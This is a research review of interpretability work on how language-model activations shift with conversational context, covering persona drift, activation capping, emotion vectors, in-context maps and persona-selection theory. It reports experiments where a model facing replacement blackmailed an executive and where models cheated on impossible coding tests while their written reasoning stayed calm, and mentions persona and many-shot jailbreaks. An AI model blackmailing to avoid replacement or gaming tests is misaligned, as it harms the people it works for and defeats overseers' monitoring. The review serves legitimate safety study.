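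If the user's text predicts most of a model's position on the axis, it may also predict much of the model's behaviour. Text can also show where a conversation is heading. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked vectors computed from the text of their replies. Two copies of the same model tended to end up in a region characteristic of that model. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's regions, some much further than others. To show that activations add predictive information, a forecast based on them therefore needs to do better than one based on the text so far and the identity of the models.

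Models' personas may also be less stable during coding than Lu and colleagues' short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift from behaviour alone, testing 23 models at different points in long sessions as coding agents. Some models drifted substantially in tone and in how they described themselves, but their answers to factual control questions hardly changed. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably restore the original persona, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely did.

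### Does a model's position predict what it does later?

Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten questions to make 2,750 first turns, and scored how far the model's reply to each was from the assistant. They then continued each conversation with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the model's second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15–27% of the variation in how often the second reply was harmful.

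This result concerns the average rate of harmful replies after a particular first turn, so it doesn't show how well the score would predict the answer to one request. Lu and colleagues also report no behaviour-only baseline, such as a forecast from the text of the first reply or from the role itself.

The role a model is playing would probably be a strong baseline for predicting its behaviour. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end of the axis, but the demon gave harmful replies more often. A low score shows that the model has left its default persona, but not what kind of character has replaced it. High scores were more informative, because harmful replies were very rare at the assistant end.

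The role prompt could also explain the correlation, even if the axis has no effect on the reply. The prompt came before the harmful request, so it could have lowered the first score and separately made a harmful reply more likely.

### What happens when researchers limit the movement?

Lu and colleagues also tested the axis by stopping activations from moving too far away from the assistant. Their method, activation capping, replaces an activation *h* with

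*h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)*,

where *v* is the axis, scaled here to length 1, and *τ* is the lowest score allowed. If *τ* is 5 and an activation scores 2, the formula adds 3*v* and raises the score to 5. An activation that scores 7 stays the same.

The researchers capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts. They also set the threshold close to the average score of the assistant's replies. Many ordinary activations are likely to fall below it, so capping affects ordinary conversations as well as unusual ones.

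The 60% figure comes from single requests under a jailbreak prompt. The evidence for longer conversations is a handful of case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that the model was becoming conscious. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen gave more cautious answers and stopped reinforcing the user's delusions.

In another case, Qwen was given the persona of a broker who sells inside information, and it answered a series of unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought its score back into the normal range without any capping. In half of the repeated runs, it refused the next harmful request, which was for help getting a fake passport. This fits the idea that position affects behaviour, but the ordinary questions also changed the text in the model's context, which could itself have made refusal more likely.

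### Does geometry make behaviour persist?

A model that has just refused one request may be more likely to refuse the next. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied this kind of persistence for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, which they define broadly enough to include any wrong answer to a factual question. They treated each 20-turn conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each state depends only on the state before it. The state is + if a reply shows the behaviour and − if it doesn't. Their measure of persistence is

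*trace = P(+ after +) + P(− after −)*.

If the previous reply doesn't affect the next one, the probabilities of + after + and − after − are the overall probabilities of + and −, so the trace is 1. On one set of harmful requests, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, which gives a trace of 1.57.

Simhi and colleagues then averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for replies with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle ranged from about 6° for wrong trivia answers in Qwen3-8B to 67° for refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Across six datasets and three models (these two and GPT-OSS-20B), larger angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers describe the models as "geometrically trapped".

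This correlation has only 18 points because each one represents a whole dataset for one model. The correlation therefore can't forecast a particular conversation or turn. The trace measures only behaviour, and the correlation doesn't show whether activations would improve a forecast of the next reply based on the previous one.

The points also cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both. This could be due to how the replies begin. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so their first-token activations should be similar to each other and different from those of other replies, whether or not refusals persist. Wrong answers to factual questions, by contrast, can begin with almost anything.

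The order of the questions could also produce persistence. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each was similar to the one before, so a model that refuses questions about weapons would refuse several in a row even if it ignored its earlier replies. To help separate this from a real effect of the conversation, they shuffled the questions in one test and, in another, compared replies to the same question after each kind of previous reply. The table gives the traces, with the last column calculated from the two probabilities the researchers report.

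| Dataset | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

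The last column covers only Llama and uses fewer questions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others, which average over three models. Even so, most of the persistence of refusal disappears when the question is held fixed. The remaining persistence is better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones.

Shuffling also weakened persistence while leaving the angles almost unchanged. For refusals on SORRY-Bench, Llama's angle was 67° before shuffling and 69° after. A large angle is therefore not enough to keep a model in the same behaviour. Simhi and colleagues conclude that coherent context is also needed, but acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. A causal test could keep the text of an earlier reply the same, replace its activations with those from a run with the opposite behaviour, and see whether the next reply changes.

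### How do models represent their users, and how quickly does this change?

A model's behaviour can also depend on what it infers about the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models encode a user's knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs in several low-dimensional subspaces instead of one general "user" direction. Projections onto directions within these subspaces predicted refusal for individual prompts, whereas the Assistant Axis work used averages. Interventions along the directions changed the user profile that the model inferred, but this doesn't by itself show that changing the profile changes refusal.

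When a user states a harmful intention, a text classifier has as much to detect as a probe does, so a classifier that uses only the prompt's wording is an important baseline. Earlier researchers had used probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to infer users' gender, age, level of education and socioeconomic status, with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. Garg predicted the same attributes with the same range of accuracies from short sequences of words and letters in users' messages, without any language model. The model may still represent its user, but the probes' accuracy isn't enough to show that it does.

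The same problem affects evidence on how quickly the representation updates. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to classify users as children, adolescents, adults or older adults, then applied them to conversations in which a user from one age group replaced a user from another after two messages. If the text announced the change, the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Otherwise it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new group.

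Each condition had only 48 conversations, and the new user's messages contained obvious clues, such as a memo about project deadlines after a question about a teddy bear. A text classifier might have switched just as quickly. The experiment measured the turn at which the probe's label changed, but not whether the model's advice changed at the same time. When asked directly, the model usually said that the user was a child, whatever the user's actual age group. Steering towards the correct group made these answers more accurate.

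Representations of the model's own state can also change early in a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity over ten turns in eight models. The average wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but by only 0.17 between turns 2 and 10. To check that the probes still worked after the first turn, the paper tested whether they separated conversations in which the model had opposite instructions. They did in all 32 combinations of model and concept, although one difference was not statistically significant. The later drift is therefore less likely to be the result of broken probes.

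### Does showing activations help people understand a model?

Karny and colleagues' interface showed users scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, computed from the model's activations at the last token of the user's message, before the model replied. In a study, 246 people chatted with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten minutes and then rated its behaviour on each trait. Some saw a chart that updated after every message, some saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and the rest saw only a list of traits.

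People who saw either chart gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations more accurate than those who saw none. Ratings were 0.32 standard deviations more accurate with the live chart than with the fixed one. The researchers defined accuracy as agreement with the model's average activation scores. The result therefore shows that seeing the readings brought people's ratings closer to them, but not that it helped people predict behaviour.

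One participant ignored the live chart, read the replies, and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy. The replies sounded supportive, so the participant may have been right about the behaviour, but the study counted the rating as a large error because the empathy score had been negative on every turn.

Karny and colleagues checked their scores against system prompts that asked for each trait at ten different strengths. The scores rose closely with the requested strength (*R²* of at least 0.90 for every trait), but this test varied the instructions and did not measure changes during a conversation. Independent ratings of the replies would provide the missing behavioural baseline. The unit of analysis would then be a person's judgement of a whole conversation, compared with what the model wrote.

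### Do emotion directions affect behaviour?

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model in public use. The researchers had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and computed a vector for each emotion from its activations on those stories. In one test, they varied the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. As the dose became more dangerous, the score for "afraid" just before the model's reply rose and the score for "calm" fell.

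They then steered an early, unreleased version of the model in a test where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, the model chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of the "anger" vector also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. The released model rarely blackmails anyone.

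The second test used programming tasks with requirements that the model couldn't meet honestly. In one example, the "desperate" score rose after each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered a way to cheat, and fell once the cheating solution passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" across a set of these tasks increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

Both steering experiments measured how often a behaviour occurred across many scenarios or tasks, and neither compared its results with a forecast from text. With "desperate" steering, the model sometimes cheated more while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. A monitor that read only the text might miss this, so activations could add useful information. But the researchers created that state artificially, so we still need to know whether high "desperate" scores that arise without steering predict cheating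 among attempts with similar text.

There is less evidence from open models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models it tested, but its figures for this are changes in the target emotion's activation, which can rise without changing what a model writes. These figures range from 16 in one model to 7,591 in another at similar steering strengths, mostly because the models' activations differ in overall geometry. *Gemotions* repeats Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public, so other researchers can test how the same vectors relate to behaviour.

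Emotion scores could also cause false alarms in a monitor. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a lasting mood. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" score first rose as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair secret. A monitor would have to distinguish that rise from the later one, when the model was deciding what to do.

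## Do models use the structures they build from the text in front of them?

The concepts of emotion and task preference appear throughout a model's training data. A prompt can also define a structure that exists nowhere else, such as a map on which "apple" is next to "car". A model's activations can come to mirror such a map, but the model may not use it.

### A map from a random walk

Hosseini and colleagues' grid of words is a version of graph tracing, an earlier experiment from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Park, Lee and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words from a random walk between neighbours. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

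The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the list grew from 200 to 1,400 words, the points came to form a recognisable grid. A new structure can also exist alongside an old one. When the researchers linked the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two components still showed the usual weekly cycle, while the third and fourth showed the new one. Even so, the model followed the new order when given enough context.

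To measure how well activations match a map, they used the Dirichlet energy,

*E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²*.

Here *hᵢ* is the average activation for word *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the map is a line, apple–car–bird, and each activation is a single number. If the activations are 0, 1 and 2, in that order, each pair of neighbours is 1 apart, so the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

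The energy also falls if all the activations shrink, and it is zero if they are identical. Researchers therefore often divide it by the same sum taken over all pairs of words.

| Positions of apple, car, bird | Energy | Sum over all pairs | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the probability of valid next words began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and can then make valid predictions. They suggest that the model does something like searching for a low-energy arrangement. They also prove that such an arrangement would show the map in its first two principal components. But other processes can also lower the energy.

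They considered a simpler explanation, that the model repeats neighbours it has already seen. They calculated how accuracy would rise if one or two sightings of a word were enough for perfect recall, and neither predicted curve matched Llama's. This doesn't rule out the possibility that recall improves gradually.

### Could recall explain both the map and the predictions?

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that a well-known mechanism, the induction circuit, is enough to produce valid answers. In this circuit, a previous-token head copies information about each word into the activation of the next word. When the walk later returns to "apple", an induction head attends to the words that followed "apple" before, such as "bird", and makes them more likely. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so any word the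 circuit makes more likely in this way is a valid answer.

Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. The table gives the approximate total probability that Llama-3.1-8B then assigned to valid next words.

| Heads switched off | Probability of valid next words | Grid still visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Yes |
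| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | No |

Without its induction heads, the model still represented the grid but lost much of its ability to continue the walk, so representing the grid is not enough for good predictions.

The grid could be a by-product of the previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with a neighbour's. Arditi imitated this by adding to each word's vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round of this turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid.

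The three-word line shows why. Suppose apple, car and bird start at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). They are all equally far apart, and the normalised energy is 0.67. After one round of mixing, they are at (1, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1). Mixing has put car exactly halfway between apple and bird without any step that infers the map, and the energy is 0.33, the same as for the evenly spaced line in the table.

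This account has gaps, as Arditi acknowledges. Real heads transform the information they copy. Previous-token heads are also active from the start, while the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more tokens can't explain that delay in Park and colleagues' plots, because after the first 50 tokens each plot covers the same number.

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, found a three-dimensional subspace that held most of the grid structure across ten walks with the same words in the same places, and removed it from the activations. This lowered the probability of valid next words from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace left it at 89.7%. After 32 copying heads had been switched off, removing the grid subspace still lowered the probability from 28% to 20%, just above the 18.8% expected by chance.

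Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads help the model. But the subspace also helps to distinguish the 16 words, and an induction circuit has to recognise a word to find its earlier occurrences, so the drop doesn't show that the model reads distances from a map. The intervention also couldn't simply be reused on another map, because the subspaces barely aligned when Ransome moved the same words to new places.

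### Two maps in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring. When both used the same 16 words in equal proportions, the model's maps of the grid and the ring appeared in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that simple recall would have blended the two maps. Applying Arditi's mixing step to the same walks could test this.

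Their energy measurements don't show that the map became clearer as the context grew. The normalised energy for the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 by 1,400 tokens, although better alignment should have lowered it.

They then took pairs of grid and ring walks that ended on the same word, and patched the final activation from one into the other. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for one map's neighbours over the other's. The patched model even favoured neighbours whose link to the last word had never appeared in the receiving walk. However, those links could have appeared in the source walk, so the activation may have carried words that the model had already recalled from that walk.

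For steering, the researchers used a less specific signal, the average grid activation minus the average ring activation. They added five times this difference to the model's activations on new ring walks, which moved its preference 45% of the way towards the grid. Random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. But the steering vector had much less effect on links missing from the walk it was added to, although a representation of the whole map should have favoured those links too. Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that recall and a representation of the map both contribute.

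### What happens when the task changes?

Graph tracing only requires the model to continue the pattern that produced the map. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use the map for something else. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and *inert* if it can be decoded but the model doesn't use it. A representation is *flexibly deployable* if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

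They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They measured the normalised energy and the correlation between distances in activation space and distances on the map. For the three-word line, activations at positions 0, 1 and 2 give a correlation of 1, while activations at positions 0, 2 and 1 give −0.5. For each model and map, they used the walk length at which this correlation was highest.

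Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, the walk was prefilled in the model's turn, so the next token continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's turn, and the model had to write an answer marker and then the next word. Models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second.

Activations matched the map about equally well whether the walk was in the model's turn or the user's turn, so the map doesn't explain the gap. Walks of 1,500 tokens didn't help. An induction circuit could explain the gap. When the walk is in the model's turn, the latest token is a word from the map, and the circuit can look up what followed that word before. When the walk is in the user's turn, other tokens come between the walk and the model's answer, so the model must first find the word where the walk stopped.

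The second experiment, *adaptive world modelling*, followed the walk with examples of an unstated rule. On a grid where "cat" is two places below "ink" and "jam" is two places below "toy", the examples might be ink → cat and toy → jam. The model then had to give the word two places below "city". The words' meanings are unrelated to their positions, so the model needs the map to find the answer.

Open models did poorly on this task. Their best results included about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid, for both the one-step and two-step rules. These scores are weak evidence that models use the map. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour is right 33.3% of the time. For the two-step rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, and the prompt shows six of them, which use 12 of the 16 words. One of the four remaining words is in the question, so a guess among the other three would also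 be right a third of the time.

Lepori and colleagues checked whether the models could learn the rule. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, accuracy was much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. They also found that the words' activations matched the map less well in the examples than in the walk, so the models had not fully carried the structure over to the new task.

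Putting three demonstrations of the task first, using the same map and words, didn't help either. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They infer this from the models' failures and didn't alter the map representations to see what changed, so the models may still have made some use of them.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them another way to build a map. Some did moderately well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

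Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often identified the grid, though an answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling them the size of the grid and that the examples linked positions on it improved their scores but didn't make them perfect.

Limiting written reasoning often hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but removing it sometimes greatly improved Flash. The researchers couldn't inspect these models' activations, so we can't tell whether the models failed because they hadn't built a map or because they didn't use the one they had. The results may not apply to later models.

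### Worked examples from other maps

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved performance on the two-step task by putting up to 32 complete demonstrations before it, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. Unlike Lepori and colleagues' demonstrations, these put the words in different places each time, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier map.

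Accuracy rose in all nine models the researchers tested, which came from seven families. It rose even when the demonstrations used a differently shaped map. Part of the gain may come from learning to eliminate words, a strategy they also consider.

The researchers trained a probe on the Qwen3 models to place words in a low-dimensional space where neighbours are close together. The final map was about equally decodable with and without demonstrations, and its normalised energy hardly changed. But it moved to a different subspace, so probes trained on prompts with demonstrations couldn't reliably read it from prompts without them. A frozen probe would therefore have made the map seem to disappear.

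To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased it by moving all the words to the same point in the probe's subspace. They then repeatedly trained a new probe and erased what it found. Compared with erasing random subspaces of the same size, this erasure hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The models therefore seem to rely more on the map when the prompt demonstrates how to use it.

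Matsutani and colleagues point out that random subspaces don't control for the loss of other information relevant to the task. Demonstrations from other settings also improved scores on ARC-AGI puzzles, tasks for web agents and the board game Othello. This shows that the prompting method works more widely, but not that a relocated map is responsible for those improvements.

### A subspace that supports answers

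Xu and colleagues' naming task gives stronger evidence that models use these structures. The prompt pairs descriptions with words, then gives a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to name it ("moon"). Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 74.6% with one example to 88.0% with 24.

Xu and colleagues corrupted different parts of the prompt, then patched in values from an uncorrupted run, but only in the subspace shared across layers. They measured how much of the right word's lost log-probability the patch restored at the best layer.

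| Corrupted part | Recovered by patching |
|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9% |
| Words in the examples | 87.8% |
| Description in the question | 98.2% |

Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less. Removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at some layers, so its probability fell to less than 37% of its original value. Keeping only the subspace preserved most of the model's performance except in the final layers.

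The effect also transferred between prompts. The researchers measured the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace for another set, and added it there. This shifted the model's preference from one word to the other almost as strongly as an intervention using the second prompt's own subspace. They had fitted the rotation on other concepts, so it wasn't specific to the words being tested.

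However, the researchers built the subspace from directions covering 95% of the variation in each layer. It may therefore contain much of what differs between any two questions, which a random subspace wouldn't. A random subspace that covers the same amount of variation would be a stricter control. Removing the subspace also had less effect as the number of examples grew, so the model may have had more ways to reach the answer without it.

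The task also differs from graph tracing, where the prompt defines a new set of relations between arbitrary words. Here, Llama had already learned about the moon and its relation to other objects in training. The examples in the prompt show which task to do and may organise that knowledge.

### Which person goes with which fact?

When a passage contains facts that a model couldn't have learned in training, the model has to bind each person to the right fact to answer questions about them. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) used lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Switching the question from Alice to Bob changes the activation at the end of the prompt. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector for moving from the first fact to the second.

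Zhou added vectors of this kind to questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and foods. If the vector works, the model should answer a question about the first person with the second person's food. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Short paragraphs with unrelated sentences | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
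| Random vectors, new lists | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |

The vector determines which fact the model uses, and the new list supplies the food. The vector also worked across six relations when Zhou rescaled it to the usual size of the change for each relation. In Qwen, a vector calibrated on "eats" performed within five percentage points of one calibrated on the new relation.

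The vector follows the order of the facts, not the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer 65.3% of the time in such lists, while one chosen by the order of names never did.

The vector's effect depends heavily on the layer. In one test on Gemma, it worked 44.3% of the time at one layer and never at the next. Activations in later layers increasingly carry the answer itself, so copying them from another list also copies the food that was the answer for that list.

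Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages with several facts about each person. For example, if Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations of words like "Berlin" formed a grid, with one axis for the person and the other for the relation.

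Shifting an activation by one place along the relation axis lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer for the next relation. Shifting the person had the corresponding effect. Disturbing the subspace also reduced accuracy, while disturbing a random subspace had little effect.

The axes transferred unevenly between subjects, such as cities and occupations. Dai and colleagues corrected for this by adding the average difference between activations in the two subjects. This made the positions easier to predict, but their formula computes a separate correction for each combination of person and relation. Applying it therefore requires knowing the position the probe is meant to predict. A single correction for all positions would be a stronger test of shared structure.

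A model can also answer questions about an object without combining its properties into one representation. *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations* used prompts that describe the size and colour of several objects. A small set of attention heads in the upper layers found and copied the requested property. These heads were necessary and sufficient for the task, so the model didn't seem to need a combined representation of each object.

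### Why are some structures used and others not?

In the binding experiments, the prompt states every fact the model needs, and the model only has to select the right one. In adaptive world modelling, the prompt never states that "wing" is two places below "city", so the model has to work it out from separate steps of the walk. Lepori and colleagues' control with coordinates supports this distinction, because accuracy rose when the prompt stated each word's position.

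Training may also matter, because readers of ordinary text often have to keep track of who did what but rarely have to infer a grid from a list of words. Zhou examined training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. After 5 billion tokens, the model's activations seemed to encode the person named in the question. By 42 billion, they followed the order of the facts, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. Training therefore produced this way of selecting facts, but the experiment doesn't show which texts were responsible or whether more practice with maps would make models use them.

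The contrast is also partly due to how the researchers chose what to test. Zhou selected layers where interventions changed answers in a separate set of examples. Lepori and colleagues selected walk lengths where activations matched the map, whether or not this helped the model answer. The studies also used different models, so they don't show how much better the same model uses stated facts than inferred maps.

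Finally, a map could be decodable in a place where later layers don't read it. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the map available to earlier layers might help, and Matsutani and colleagues' results suggest that its subspace matters. But demonstrations both change the map's location and show the model what the task is. To separate the two effects, researchers could move the map from a prompt without demonstrations into the subspace that the model uses when demonstrations are present. If accuracy rose, location would be part of the explanation. If it didn't, the shift in location that demonstrations cause might only accompany the change that makes the map useful.

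## Why do representations change with context?

A model's activations change when its context contains a conversation about chakras, a villain's biography or a random walk over words. Researchers have explained such changes as belief updating, as a choice between characters, and as a result of how ordinary text is organised. These explanations overlap, but they make different predictions, and some are easier to disprove by experiment than others.

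### Context as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept. In the main experiments, the concept is a persona, such as a psychopath. The model starts with low odds that the persona applies. Example answers that a psychopath would give raise the odds, and so does steering towards the persona.

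By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the concept applies than if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The researchers' equation is

*log odds = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ*.

Here *b* is the log odds before any examples, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* sets how much evidence they provide. *m* is the steering strength, and *a* is its effect per unit. The formula uses *α* to discount later examples because earlier work had found diminishing returns. If every example counted equally, *α* would be 0. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is *1/(1 + e⁻ˡ)*, where *l* is the log odds.

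Suppose, for illustration, that *a* = 1, *b* = −4, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5. With 9 examples and no steering, the log odds are −4 + √9 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. Steering with *m* = 1 raises the log odds to 0 and the probability to 0.50.

| Examples | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
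| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples without steering, but after only 9 with it. The same steering vector raises the persona's probability by 23 percentage points at 9 examples and by only 3 when there are none. Behaviour can therefore change quickly when this probability is near 50%, even though the log odds are rising smoothly.

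### How well does the equation predict answers?

The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples for each of five personas, then asked it whether a statement was something it would say. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest. They fitted the four constants to the average answers at some steering strengths and used them to predict the averages at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ones.

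The fit was about as good in Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also high (0.96) for a task that resembles opposite day, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

These are strong results for an equation with four constants, but the test is fairly easy. The researchers held out steering strengths, not whole personas, so much of the prediction is interpolation along a smooth curve. Every persona example also pointed the same way, whereas real conversations contain mixed evidence. The constants describe averages over 100 random prompts for each condition, so the fit is weak evidence about any one conversation.

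Any process that adds separate contributions from context and steering to the log odds would produce the same curves, so a good fit doesn't establish that the model does Bayesian inference. The discount *α* also departs from textbook Bayesian inference, which would count independent examples equally however many came before.

Some observations count against the equation, at least outside the conditions in which the researchers fitted it. Strong steering pushed answers back towards chance, even after many examples, and steering had no clear effect on the model phi-4-mini-instruct. The equation also uses the same *a* in every context, so context can change the size of steering's effect on the probability but not its direction. Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction reversed after the chakras conversation. To fit that result, *a* would have to depend on the conversation.

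Irrelevant text shouldn't change the odds that a claim is true, yet random letters clearly changed the truth scores from Schouten and colleagues' probes. Either those probes weren't measuring belief, or the model updates on text that isn't evidence.

### Context as a choice of character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as continuing a script. The opening prompt gives a rough description of a character, and each exchange adds to or overwrites that description. In this account, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the text so far instead of settling on one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

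They compare this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it. The chatbot only has to give answers that are consistent with its previous ones, so if the user asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

The role-play account also suggests how to tell apart the sources of a false statement. If a model is making something up, its answers should vary in meaning when regenerated. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answers should stay much the same. If it is playing a deceptive character, the answers should change with what the listener knows. Gemma's uniformly wrong answers about chakras look more like a character's settled view than invention.

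Anthropic's version is more specific about training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their formal statement, training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the text of a conversation narrows it further. On this view, a long prompt full of compliant answers to harmful requests works as a jailbreak because it is overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

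Role selection explains why truth readings alternated as Gemma argued each side of a debate, since the character changed with every turn. An equation that only counts examples doesn't predict this alternation unless the hidden concept is which character is currently speaking. Role selection also fits the weak effect of the science-fiction stories.

Persona selection also has some support from inside models. Marks and colleagues note that Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis in base models, which have had no assistant training, and that it seems to represent helpful human characters there. They also cite a feature in GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and strongly controls emergent misalignment. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes are as accurate in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions, and takes this as support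 for persona selection. But equal accuracy shows only that the information was there before instruction tuning, which is also consistent with other accounts. Marks and colleagues caution that representations reused from earlier training may be the easiest to interpret, so they would be overrepresented in what researchers find.

### Where talk of a role explains little

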